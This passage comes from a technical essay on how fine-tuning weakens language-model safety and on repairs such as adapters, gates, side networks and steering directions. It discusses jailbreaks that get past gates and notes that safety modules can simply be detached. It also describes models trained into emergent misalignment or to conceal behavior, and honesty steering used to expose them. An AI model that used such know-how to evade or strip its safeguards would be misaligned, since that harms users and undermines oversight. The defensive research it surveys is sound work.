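| Qwen3-8B, math | 6.8 | 76.8 | 7.0 | 81.6 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, science | 9.4 | 55.4 | 10.8 | 47.4 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 5.1 | 74.1 | 3.6 | 69.9 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 27.0 | 75.3 | 14.2 | 76.8 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 6.8 | 77.7 | 5.7 | 75.9 | 9.7 |

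Safe LoRA reduced harmful answers in six of the eight cases but increased them in the other two, both of which were science cases. It also lowered accuracy in five cases, by up to eight points. An operator who chose the safest version instead could lose much more accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B on math, 2.5% of that version's answers were harmful, but its accuracy was 49.7%, not far above the model's 45.9% before any math training.

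Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, object that a hard projection throws away useful learning along with the harmful part. Their alternative splits the update into four blocks, according to whether its inputs and its outputs lie in the main directions of $V$. It keeps the block for which both do, and multiplies each of the others by

$$\gamma_b = \frac{1}{1 + E_b/E_{\text{ref}}}$$

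where $E_b$ is the block's size (the sum of its squared entries) and $E_{\text{ref}}$ is the size of the kept block plus 5% of the total. A block as large as this reference shrinks by half, and one nine times as large shrinks to a tenth.

To test the repair, the researchers used adapters trained on instruction-following data with some unsafe examples mixed in, because they found that purely harmless data had inconsistent effects. The adapter for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct complied with 61% of harmful requests. The rate was 62% with Safe LoRA and 1.7% with the softer correction. But the softer correction also removed 3.8 of the 9.4 points that training had added to the model's instruction-following score. With Gemma-3-4B-it, both methods restored most of the safety without reducing the score. The softer correction therefore only partly answers the objection, since it too can discard useful learning.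 The researchers identified refusals by matching common phrases and reported results from one training seed.

Other methods try to keep updates away from safety-related directions during training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that this protection is unstable, because even if the first training steps avoid those directions, the curvature of the training loss can bend later steps back toward them. Under the paper's conditions, the decline in alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time makes the decline 16 times larger. Vishnubhotla and colleagues often saw safety recover as training continued, so this can't describe every fine-tune. The argument also applies less directly to Safe LoRA, which makes its correction after training has finished.

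Projection poses a particular problem for value modules because $V$ includes the model's usual way of giving advice as well as its safety behavior. If the churches' tradition module departs from that advice, a projection onto $V$ might weaken the tradition's influence along with any unsafe changes. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Repairing the model by merging or patching

SafeMERGE uses the same comparison with $V$ to find suspicious layers, but then mixes in a second adapter trained on safe answers to harmful requests. Each suspicious layer receives a weighted average of the two adapters' updates, and the other layers stay as they are. A developer can train the safety adapter once and reuse it for different tasks. Djuhera and colleagues compared this method with four others after math training. "Safety vector" refers to RESTA, which subtracts a weight change associated with unsafe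 behavior, and "whole-model merge" refers to a variant that merges the trained model with an instruction-tuned one. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B: math accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful answers | Qwen2.5-7B: math accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before math training | 73.8 | 11.3 | 54.6 | 14.2 |
| After math training | 78.2 | 28.3 | 77.0 | 22.1 |
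| Safety data mixed into training | 77.4 | 12.5 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Safety vector | 74.2 | 11.9 | 56.3 | 18.3 |
| Whole-model merge | 77.1 | 13.5 | 65.7 | 17.7 |
| Safe LoRA | 77.9 | 15.1 | 78.1 | 19.4 |
| SafeMERGE | 78.5 | 8.8 | 78.4 | 10.1 |

SafeMERGE gave the fewest harmful answers without lowering math accuracy. It made both models safer than they were at the start, which is possible because the second adapter adds new safety training instead of just restoring the old. General knowledge and instruction-following scores stayed within two points of the original for every method, but they don't measure whether a repaired model refuses more harmless requests. The best threshold for identifying suspicious layers varied somewhat between models, so an operator may have to tune it.

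Mixing safety examples into the training data is simpler and did nearly as well. But it has to happen during training, and *AsFT* (2025) found that two methods of this kind worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates.

In *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024) addressed mistaken refusals directly. They computed one task vector that makes a model safer and another that makes it refuse less. They then dropped some of the changes in each vector, kept the most important ones from conflicting, and added both vectors to the model. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, the success rate of jailbreaks on new requests fell from 21% to 7.5%, and refusals of harmless requests in XSTest fell from 8% to 3.3%. General abilities stayed the same. One safety-only method in the comparison raised mistaken refusals to 35%. The patched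 models were already aligned, so the results don't show how well patching repairs damage from later training.

A good average can also hide failures on particular requests. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) therefore limits the share of safety examples on which a model gets worse by more than a set amount. Suppose a repaired model improves slightly on 95 requests and gets much worse on five about self-harm. Its average could look fine, but it would fail a 2% limit because it got much worse on 5% of the requests.

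### Does easy removal show that safety is separate?

Even if a little training can weaken refusals in a model that still writes fluently, safety isn't necessarily a separate layer that someone could take off and put back. Refusals would be just as easy to lose if safety training had slightly adjusted mechanisms that the model also uses for other purposes.

If fine-tuning removes a separate safety layer, the model's other behavior should stay intact, and putting the layer back should restore refusals without disturbing what the model has learned since. If safety instead depends on mechanisms that other behavior also uses, that behavior will probably change too, and the old safety update may no longer work with the changed weights.

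Fine-tuning also changes behavior other than refusals. When Guo and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 69% to 55%, although refusals fell far more. This is only weak evidence against a separate layer, because a broad update could damage several separate parts at once. The adapters trained on more data fit the idea of a separate layer better, because with them the Llama model refused much less often but lost only a few points on MMLU.

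*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) offers more direct support for a separate layer. It found that safety training with an adapter changes a model's weights along directions nearly perpendicular to their main directions. The largest cosine similarity was typically below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 when safety training changed all the weights. But two random sets of eight directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would also have a largest similarity well below 0.1, so the adapter may have missed the main directions by chance. Perpendicular weight changes can also still affect the same behavior. Finally, the result concerns safety trained into an adapter. Developers often train safety into all the weights, and in that case Ponkshe and colleagues found no subspace that served safety alone.

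Refusals are easy to restore after fine-tuning, but this doesn't establish the layer idea. Guo and colleagues brought harmful answers back to zero with at most a few dozen safety examples, usually with little loss of other abilities. Starting each answer with an apology restored some refusals without any training. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* concludes that fine-tuning shifts safety behavior to less influential parts of the model instead of erasing it. These findings show that the model keeps much of what it needs to refuse, but not that the old safety update would still work, because retraining finds a new update suited to the current weights.

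The safety vector comes closer to testing that, and its results are evidence against a separate layer. In the Qwen2.5 model, it removed 20.7 of the 22.4 points that training had added to math accuracy but reversed less than half of the rise in harmful answers. In Marchenko Breneur and colleagues' tests, a safety vector restored most refusals in both models, but their instruction-following scores fell below their levels before fine-tuning. A cleaner vector or a better choice of strength might reduce these losses. SafeMERGE shows that a model can have both good math and strong refusals, although it needed a new safety adapter and a choice of layers.

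On balance, the evidence suggests that safety training slightly adjusts mechanisms the model also uses for other things, and that after further fine-tuning, the model's ability to recognize harm lasts better than its tendency to act on that recognition. Consistent with this, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* found that safety training changes MLP weights only minimally. The same caution applies to other values. If the churches' model stops favoring tradition after being fine-tuned on bookkeeping, that doesn't show that tradition was a separate part. Adding the original task vector again could restore only some of the traditional advice and undo some of the bookkeeping training.

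## Keeping the value module outside a frozen model

A developer who can't cut a value out of a trained model can freeze all its weights and train a separate part that reads what the model computes and changes its output. It then matters less whether refusal and helpfulness share neurons inside the model, because the new part has its own weights. An ordinary adapter works this way if the operator keeps it in its own file. Newer designs add control over when the separate part acts, or move it farther from the model's computation. The closest designs adjust activations inside the network, and the most distant uses a second model to edit finished answers.

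### Corrections between layers

Ekin, Choi and Jie (2026), in *LARA*, put the extra part between a model's layers. Each layer adds its result to a running sum, the residual stream, and passes the sum on. At six of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the team inserted a small module that reads the stream's vector $h$ and adds a correction:

$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,W^{\uparrow}W^{\downarrow}\,\mathrm{LN}(h)$$

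LN rescales the vector to a standard size, $W^{\downarrow}$ reduces its 1,536 numbers to $r = 128$, and $W^{\uparrow}$ expands them again. $\alpha$ is fixed, but the operator can change $\gamma$ after training. Setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the correction, so the model's output is bit-for-bit identical to the original's.

LARA did about as well as an ordinary adapter with a similar number of trained weights. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell on unseen code from 5.34 to 1.70 with LARA and to 1.75 with the adapter.

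Adapters in the weights have an adjustable strength, the $\gamma$ in $W + \gamma BA$, although Ekin and colleagues present their $\gamma$ as a control that such adapters do not offer. An operator who keeps $BA$ separate from $W$ can change the adapter's strength for every request. Merging the adapter into the weights fixes its strength, but the operator can still subtract it and add it again at another strength.

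The experiment is more useful for measuring how far such a control can be adjusted. At $\gamma = 0.5$, perplexity on code was 2.01, between the original and trained values. At $\gamma = 3$, it was 219, far worse than with no module. A single module in the middle of the network was much more stable, with a perplexity of 5.51 at $\gamma = 3$. Weakening a trained correction therefore seems safer than amplifying it, especially when it acts at several layers.

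LARA can also hold several modules at once. The team trained seven, for general instructions, mathematics, medicine, summarization, two sets of code, and answers that people prefer. A small router reads the model's activations at one layer and gives each module $m_i$ a share $p_i$ of the correction, separately for every token:

$$h \leftarrow h + \sum_{i=1}^{7} p_i\,m_i(h), \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1$$

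With all seven modules loaded, each kept 87% to 100% of its score when run alone. Together they added 33 megabytes to a model that takes up about 3 gigabytes of memory. The team compares this with 21.6 gigabytes for seven complete copies of the model, but seven of the ordinary adapters it tested would add only about 31 megabytes.

The scores are also only indirect measures of how a model behaves. Six are perplexities, and the seventh is the share of answer pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the better score. The comparison also leaves out the base model's results on these tests. Without them, the ratios don't show how much of each module's effect survived, because a module that had little effect to begin with would also keep nearly all of its score. Ekin and colleagues acknowledge that they measured when the preference module was active, but not whether it improved the text.

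Six of the seven behaviors are each tied to a kind of task, which makes routing easier. On medical text, the router gave the medical module 94% of the weight. It had trouble only with the two code modules, giving the second just 56% of the weight on its own data. This did little harm because either module's correction suits code. Confusing a tradition module with an independence module would do more harm, because the two would lead the model to recommend different things.

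### Scaling an adapter by risk

A router chooses among modules, while a gate sets how strongly one module acts. *CLEAR* (2026) attaches a gate to a safety adapter, so that the adapted matrix becomes

$$W' = W + g(x)\,\Delta W, \qquad 0 \le g(x) \le 1$$

where $\Delta W$ is the adapter's update and $g(x)$ depends on the user's request $x$. This is an adapter in the weights with adjustable strength, the very thing that LARA's authors say such adapters lack.

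The model first reads the request with the adapter off. A small network, the gate, uses the activations from three middle and later layers to compute $g$, which stays fixed for the whole answer. The training data contained about 260,000 harmful and harmless requests, including some of each written in the style of a jailbreak. The gate learned to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, with extra weight on pairs it had confused. The adapter learned only from safe answers to harmful requests.

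The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded | Unsafe XSTest requests refused | Harmless XSTest requests refused | Math (GSM8K) | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.3 | 88.5 | 2.8 | 75.1 | 66.8 |
| All weights trained | 2.0 | 94.0 | 10.8 | 66.3 | 63.9 |
| Adapter without a gate | 0.0 | 82.5 | 6.4 | 66.7 | 64.2 |
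| Adapter with a gate | 0.5 | 92.5 | 4.8 | 73.5 | 63.6 |

The adapter without a gate reached zero, so the drop from 32.3% to 0.5% did not require the gate. The gate preserved most of the model's math ability and led to fewer mistaken refusals, but it did not protect general knowledge, where the gated version scored lowest of the four. A fully closed gate restores the original model exactly, so the three points lost on MMLU can only have come from a gate that was partly open on ordinary exam questions.

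In the smaller Gemma-2-2B-it, the gated adapter refused 9.6% of harmless requests, twice as many as the original model and more than the adapter without a gate. A gate's quality seems to depend on the model it reads. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the chance that a harmful request received a higher gate score than a harmless one rose from 78% in the model with half a billion weights to 96% in the one with 7 billion. In the largest of the four, math scores did not change.

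*CLEAR* acknowledges that a harmless request can open the gate and that a harmful one with a low score bypasses the adapter. Because the gate runs only once, it also can't respond if an answer starts well and becomes harmful later.

A gate may also have learned to recognize the wrong thing. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes detectors that can respond to the wrapping of a jailbreak instead of the harm inside it. Such a detector looks perfect if testers compare wrapped harmful requests with plain harmless ones, so they need to test harmless requests in the same wrapping to expose the mistake. Adding wrapped examples to the training data fixed the problem at only some places in the network. A gate for the churches' tradition module could fail in the same way by opening in response to religious vocabulary. It would then open for a question about a chapel's acoustics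 but stay closed when somebody asked, without religious words, whether to leave an ageing parent.

### Mixing two sets of output scores

A module can also leave the activations alone and change only the model's choice of words. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, a paper from Apple, let a small side network compute a second set of scores. The combined model is

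$$M(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl[\lambda\,z_{\text{base}}(x) + (1-\lambda)\,z_{\text{side}}(h_{\text{base}}(x))\bigr]$$

where $z_{\text{base}}$ and $z_{\text{side}}$ are the two sets of scores. The side network reads the base model's activations, $h_{\text{base}}$, but never changes them.

Suppose only two openings are possible, "Sure" and "Sorry". The base model gives them scores of 3 and 1, and the side network gives them 0 and 4. At $\lambda = 1$, only the base model's scores are used, and the probability of "Sorry" is 12%. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the averaged scores are 1.5 and 2.5, and the probability rises to 73%. At $\lambda = 0$, only the side network's scores are used, and the probability is 98%.

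The team added a classifier, also a small side network, to set $\lambda$. If the classifier labels a request safe, $\lambda$ is 1. If not, $\lambda$ drops to a value the operator chooses. In the main results that value was 0, so the side network wrote the whole answer.

They used Zephyr-7B, a model tuned to follow instructions but without explicit safety training, so that any safety would come from the new part. They tried two kinds of side network. One is a scaled-down transformer that adds less than 1% to the computation. The other is a copy of the base model's last two layers, trained further, which adds about 6%. In the table, MT-Bench measures conversation quality on a scale up to 10. StrongREJECT measures how far a model helps with harmful requests, so lower is safer, and JailbreakBench gives the percentage of safe responses.

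| Version | MT-Bench | MMLU | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7.07 | 51.2 | 0.58 | 15 |
| Ordinary safety adapter | 6.37 | 46.0 | 0.04 | 66 |
| Small side network and classifier | 6.89 | 48.7 | 0.04 | 74 |
| Copied layers and classifier | 7.07 | 50.2 | 0.11 | 55 |

The small side network and the ordinary adapter both lowered the StrongREJECT score by 93%, but the side network kept about 98% of the MT-Bench score, while the adapter kept only 90%. As with CLEAR, the separate part mainly helped the model keep its general ability while becoming safer.

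Most of that benefit depended on the classifier. Without it, the best fixed setting of the small network, $\lambda = 0.4$, lowered the StrongREJECT score by only 45%, and lower settings quickly damaged the model's ordinary answers. With the classifier, the small network could run at full strength even though it writes poorly, because it only had to answer requests labelled unsafe.

Poor writing may be good enough for refusals. StrongREJECT gives low scores to unhelpful answers, so poor writing could account for part of the 93%. Advice about an ageing parent has to be good as well as traditional, so a value module would probably need something closer to the copied layers.

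The MMLU scores support this. Both versions used the same classifier and gave exactly the base model's answer on any question it labelled safe, so their losses must come from exam questions it wrongly flagged. On those questions, the model lost 2.5 points with the small network and only 1 with the copied layers. The damage from a wrong label therefore depends on how well the module can perform the base model's tasks.

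Krishna and colleagues never combined more than two modules, one to classify and one to write. They point out that a poor classifier could reduce safety, but because the modules are separate, a developer can replace the classifier without retraining anything else.

### A value signal fed back as extra tokens

In *Toward Stable Value Alignment*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's activations are a poor place to keep a value because every layer and every new token changes them. Their system, SVGT, does the value computation in a separate space and passes the result back to the model.

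An encoder reads the activations at one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, and compresses them into a value state $z$ of 128 or 256 numbers. One part of the encoder looks at the current state by itself, and another takes the user's request into account, since the same sentence can be harmless after one question and harmful after another. A classifier then computes a risk score $s$, which is zero if the state looks safe. If $s$ is positive, the module computes a correction:

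$$\Delta z = -\eta\,\frac{s}{\lVert\nabla s\rVert^2}\,\nabla s$$

Here $\nabla s$ is the direction in which risk rises fastest, and $\eta$ is normally 1. If the value states are points on a map with a straight border between safe and risky territory, the correction is an arrow from the current point to the nearest point on the border.

Next, the module turns the arrow into five to ten vectors called bridge tokens, each of which mixes the model's current state with the correction. The module inserts them after the user's request, and the later layers treat them like a few extra words in the request. After every five tokens of the answer, the module computes new bridge tokens and blends them with the old ones, weighting the new ones at 20% and the old ones at 80%, so unlike CLEAR's gate, it can respond when an answer changes course.

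On HarmBench, SVGT reduced the share of successful attacks by 72% to 80% in four models. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the share fell from 67.0% to 18.5%, compared with 25.5% for an adapter trained on preferences and 37.0% for a safety prompt. With trained tokens that stayed the same throughout the answer, the share was 31.5%, so part of the benefit comes from the value signal or from updating it. Verdicts from three other judge models closely matched those of HarmBench's own classifier on a sample of 100 requests. Mistaken refusals rose only from 14.8% to 16.4%, while knowledge scores fell by two points and math scores by three. The main practical drawback is that answers took 52% to 65% longer.

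The paper's tests support a modest version of the stability claim in its title. On familiar kinds of data, the classifier had a 96% chance of ranking a harmful example above a harmless one. This fell to 79% on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations absent from its training. A simpler classifier that read the same activations directly fell much further, from 88% to 55%, which is close to guessing. The complete system still cut successful attacks on ToxicChat from 67% to 23%. Chen, Sun and colleagues estimate that the classifier fails in about 10% of cases, particularly when role-play or several steps of reasoning hide the harmful intent.

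The classifier that defines the value space is a single linear layer, so the border on the map is straight. A straight border has the same perpendicular everywhere, so the arrow always points the same way and only its length changes. The module in effect adds one number to the model's own state, the distance into risky territory. That may be enough for safety, but ten Schwartz values would need at least ten such directions and some way to weigh them against each other. The paper proposes swapping in modules for different cultures, and notes that nobody has studied how several competing modules would interact.

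Some of its examples also show the safety module changing answers that have little to do with safety. When asked whether IQ tests are meaningful, the original Llama model replied that they are meaningful within a limited scope and that people disagree. With SVGT, it answered "Yes, I think IQ tests are meaningful." When asked whether violent rallies are acceptable for a good cause, the original model answered with a firm no, while the guided model called violence "generally not considered an acceptable means of protest." The paper presents these changes as greater flexibility. They are single examples and could be due to chance, but an operator who installed the module for safety might not want it to soften the model's position on political violence.

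### Rewriting the finished answer

VISA, the system from the study in which math training shifted cultural values, keeps the module entirely outside. The base model writes its answer as usual, and then Chen, Yang and colleagues pass the text through three other models. A detector estimates how strongly the answer promotes or opposes each of the ten Schwartz values, from −1 to 1. A translator turns an instruction such as "make this more conservation-oriented" into a change in those ten numbers. Adding the two gives a target profile:

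$$v_{\text{target}} = \mathrm{clip}(v_{\text{original}} + \Delta v,\,-1,\,1)$$

where "clip" cuts off anything beyond the ends of the scale. Finally, a rewriter produces a new version of the answer to fit the target.

The team trained the rewriter, based on Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning. For each answer it produced eight versions, and training favored those with an above-average reward. The reward is

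$$R = 1 + \cos(v_{\text{new}}, v_{\text{target}}) + C$$

where the cosine measures how well the new text's profile matches the target. $C$ is a consistency score from another model, which checks whether the original text implies the new one and the reverse. Without $C$, the rewriter could reach any profile by writing about something else.

The table compares VISA with older general-purpose models that received a prompt for the same task. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

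| Rewriter | Value match | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|
| VISA | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-4B without the training | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini, short prompt | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, short prompt | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, detailed rules | 0.76 | 0.49 |

VISA preserved the content best, with a much smaller model than its competitors, but its value match was only average. Training raised the match by just 0.04, and all the methods scored between 0.67 and 0.76. The comparison also omits the unedited answers. These would preserve the content perfectly and might already match their targets fairly well, because many of the changes in the training data were small or affected only some of the values. Human raters did prefer VISA's rewrites in 57% of comparisons. In another test, which required a minimum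 score on both measures, a rewriter of the same size succeeded about half the time, and one based on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 65% of the time.

A deeper limit is that the rewriter is instructed not to change the core advice. If the original recommends buying one stock, the rewriter must not recommend a bond, but it may describe the purchase as ambitious or as carefully calculated, depending on the target. Suppose the base model tells a church member to take the job far from the parent. VISA could use traditional language to present the move as a way to provide for the family, but it could not suggest staying. A test that looked for traditional wording would count this as a success, even though a member of the students' union would have received the same recommendation.

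The instructions and the reward both discourage the rewriter from reversing the base model's advice. A rewrite that did so would lose most of its consistency score. A developer could relax that part of the reward, but the rewriter would then have to work out what the person should do, a task meant for the base model.

### What freezing the model guarantees

Removal is exact in all of these designs. The operator restores the original model by setting $\gamma$ or $g$ to 0, setting $\lambda$ to 1, leaving out the bridge tokens, or skipping the rewrite. Deleting an ordinary adapter works just as well if the underlying model hasn't changed. The advantage of these designs is that they require the model to stay unchanged, so nobody has to subtract a value from weights that later training has changed.

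Exact removal has a drawback for safety, because a module protects users only while it is attached. Without its side network, Zephyr-7B is as unsafe as before. A company that runs the model on its own servers can make sure the module stays on, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave it off. They don't need the fine-tuning it takes to weaken a model whose safety training is in its weights. This hardly matters for the churches' tradition module, which is meant to be removable.

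Freezing a model keeps its weights fixed, but the value module still changes the model's answers whenever it acts, and the learned gate that activates it will sometimes open at the wrong time. Rivadeneira Quintero's skill modules could avoid this because each gate opened only for a fixed format, but harmful requests have no fixed format.

The modules also depend on the model they are supposed to be separate from. Krishna and colleagues measured how much their classifiers gained from reading the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. In detecting factual errors in summaries, a side network that read the activations ranked a faulty summary above a sound one 88% of the time, compared with 61% for an independent model of about the same size. For hate speech, which is easier to detect from the wording alone, the figures were 98% and 92%. Much of the knowledge needed to apply a standard therefore stays in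 the base model, and the external module learns to use it.

This dependence limits how long the module will work. If nobody trains the base model again, the module keeps its effect indefinitely. But fine-tuning the base model to teach it bookkeeping, for example, would alter the activations that the gate and the encoder learned to read, and none of these studies tests whether they would still work. Adding a bookkeeping adapter instead would leave the base weights frozen but could also alter the activations, which brings back the problem of interference between modules. VISA should be the least affected because it reads only the finished text.

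VISA's rewriter can also help when a model must be trained further. Chen, Yang and colleagues used it to produce versions of the math training data with different value profiles, and searched for a profile that improved math without shifting the model's values. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced the shift in values by 43%, with almost the same math accuracy as ordinary training. The method protects the values already in the weights but doesn't move them into a separate part.

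### From one standard to several values

Except for VISA's, the experiments that measured behavior all tested safety, which suits a gate unusually well. Most requests are harmless, so the module can usually stay inactive. When it does act, the right response is often a refusal. If the gate stays closed by mistake on an ordinary question, the user gets the base model's normal answer, which is usually the desired one.

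None of this holds for a community's values. If the tradition gate stays closed by mistake, the church member gets advice shaped by the base model's leanings rather than neutral advice, with no sign that the module was inactive. The operator could leave the module on all the time, but then it could affect unrelated answers, which the gate was meant to prevent.

*VALUEFLOW* (2026) sets a more suitable standard, under which a model is steerable if it can express several chosen values together, each at a specified strength. VISA's target profile also specifies several values and their strengths, though the rewriter applies it to how an answer is framed. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* also combines several values, by adding the directions for all the values a user has selected, but it adds them inside the model's activations, where the directions can overlap.

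An external design could try to meet the standard by giving each value its own side network. For the question about the parent, the scores for the next token would then be

$$z = \lambda_0\,z_{\text{base}} + \lambda_1\,z_{\text{tradition}} + \lambda_2\,z_{\text{independence}}$$

with the three strengths adding up to 1. Each network would be separate, and the operator could remove any of them exactly. But the formula averages preferences about the next word. If one network favors "stay" and the other favors "go", a small change in the strengths could reverse the recommendation, while a moderate position, such as taking the job for a year and arranging care in the meantime, would emerge only if one of the networks already gave it a high score. To find such a compromise, some part of the system has to consider both values together.

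## Moving a value module to another model

The churches' provider will eventually replace its base model with a newer one and would like to keep the tradition module. If the new model's matrices are the same sizes as the old one's, the module's file will load without an error. Whether the module still makes the advice more traditional depends on how closely the two models are related.

### Why a module depends on its base model

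A task vector has a meaning only relative to the weights it changes. As in merging, the obstacle is that reordering a network's neurons leaves its answers the same. Take two successive matrices, $W_1$ and $W_2$, with a function $\sigma$ between them that acts on each number separately. For any matrix $P$ that only shuffles the order of the neurons,

$$W_2P^\top\,\sigma(PW_1x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$$

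Neuron 5 might respond to family duty in the original network and to car parts in the shuffled one, so an update that strengthens neuron 5 would have quite different effects in the two networks. An update $\tau_1$ to $W_1$ has to become $P\tau_1$ to fit the shuffled network.

In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) looked for such a shuffle between two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The versions had the same architecture but different pretraining data. When the team added the old version's task vectors to the new version without reordering them, accuracy fell on all four image tasks, by up to 22 points. The team then paired attention heads by their singular values, which don't depend on the order of the neurons, and matched the neurons within each pair. With the reordered task vectors, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 5 points.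 That is at most about a tenth of what fine-tuning can add, since the new version started below 50% on every task and fine-tuning had brought the old one well above 95% on three of them.

Even with the neurons in the right order, an adapter's inputs can differ between models. The adapter adds $\gamma BAx$, where $x$ is the activations from the base model. *GRAFT* (Dinh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that further training of the base model changes these activations, so the adapter receives inputs unlike those it was trained on and no longer makes the correction it learned. Activation directions have a similar problem, because the 17th number in one model's activations need not correspond to the 17th in another's.

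### Between fine-tunes of the same model

A value module is easiest to move between two models fine-tuned from the same base, because they normally keep the same arrangement of neurons. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested such a move in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, using a direction for honesty from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw, and a user asked about it. The model answered each question twice, once with an instruction to report truthfully and once with an instruction to deflect. A simple classifier then found the boundary between the activations for honest and dishonest answers.

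Write $\hat v$ for the direction perpendicular to this boundary, $\rho$ for a token's position along it and $m$ for the position of the boundary. The team steered only tokens on the dishonest side ($\rho < m$), in one of two ways:

$$h' = h + (s-\rho)\,\hat v \qquad\text{or}\qquad h' = h + 2\alpha(m-\rho)\,\hat v$$

The first moves every such token to the same target position $s$. The second pushes each token in proportion to its distance from the boundary, so a token just below $m$ hardly moves.

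Next, the team fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, which made it emergently misaligned. They then steered the fine-tuned model with the direction from the original model. MASK tests whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure.

| Version | Honesty on MASK (%) | Misaligned rate (%) | Mean alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | 0.0 | 98.7 |
| After risky financial advice | 46.2 | 40.7 | 45.2 |
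| Steered to a fixed target | 79.4 | 24.2 | 60.9 |
| Steered in proportion to distance | 74.6 | 20.8 | 60.6 |

The direction still made the model more honest than it had been before the harmful training, but at least half of the misaligned answers remained. This is plausible because a person can sincerely give bad advice, such as recommending a poor investment.

Herbster and colleagues conclude that the harmful training did not rotate the honesty direction, but they didn't extract a new direction from the misaligned model for comparison, and a direction can rotate somewhat and still be useful. The old direction also worked in their other test of this kind, which used models trained to conceal a behavior. An investigator who could steer with it uncovered the behavior in 83% to 91% of cases, compared with 42% to 44% without steering.

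The side effects depended on the steering method. In the original model, steering to a fixed target lowered MMLU accuracy from 82.2% to 65.8%, while proportional steering lowered it only to 78.9%. Many ordinary tokens fell on the dishonest side of the boundary, and fixed-target steering moved all of them a long way. A supplier who reuses a direction on a new fine-tune therefore also has to recheck the boundary.

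### Between languages

A direction can also move between languages within one model. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, computed a refusal direction from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and wrote it into the weights:

$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat s\,\bar w^\top$$

where $\hat s$ is the direction scaled to length 1 and $\bar w$ is the average row of $W$. A direction from English requests raised refusals of harmful Arabic requests from 72% to 87% in a small Llama model, and from 35% to 78% in Yi-6B-Chat. In Yi, a direction from Arabic requests reached only 51%, so a supplier may do better to extract a direction in the language the model handles best.

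*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found similar transfer between English and Chinese in a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The same direction had no effect on an ordinary left-to-right model. Refusal directions therefore seem to transfer much more easily between languages than between architectures.

Moving a value module is harder when the language skill is in a separately fine-tuned model. An early solution, *Chat Vector* (2024), subtracted the weights of the pretrained Llama 2 from those of its chat version and added the difference to Llama 2 models that had been further pretrained in another language. Sun, Baek and Kim's personality vectors also transferred to Korean, Chinese and vision models.

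Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, combined parts of two models instead of adding whole task vectors. They fine-tuned one copy of an instruction-tuned model on 2,000 English safety examples and another on 70,000 to 80,000 examples in a language such as Korean. For the attention weights and the MLP weights of each layer, they measured how much training had changed that part relative to its original size, then divided by the sum over all parts:

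$$n_i = \frac{\lVert\theta_i^{\text{tuned}}-\theta_i^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\lVert\theta_i^{\text{base}}\rVert}, \qquad p_i = \frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}$$

If, for example, an MLP accounts for 1.8% of the total in the safety model and 1.5% in the Korean model, the hybrid uses the safety model's version. If the two shares are within 0.1 percentage points of each other, the hybrid averages the two versions. A simpler variant applies the same rule to whole layers.

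The table shows averages over Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, except for the knowledge test, which doesn't include Telugu. The unsafe percentages come from the judge model whose labels matched human labels more often (85.5% of the time).

| Version | Llama: unsafe | Llama: knowledge | Llama: math | Qwen: unsafe | Qwen: knowledge | Qwen: math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.6 | 37.3 | 51.5 | 22.2 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
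| Language training only | 37.8 | 35.3 | 48.8 | 32.3 | 38.7 | 53.8 |
| English safety training only | 16.0 | 34.6 | 48.7 | 21.6 | 40.7 | 54.2 |
| Plain addition | 23.0 | 35.7 | 50.0 | 25.7 | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| Swapping whole layers | 18.7 | 36.0 | 50.2 | 21.5 | 40.6 | 55.4 |
| Swapping attention and MLPs | 19.3 | 36.2 | 50.7 | 21.8 | 40.7 | 56.4 |

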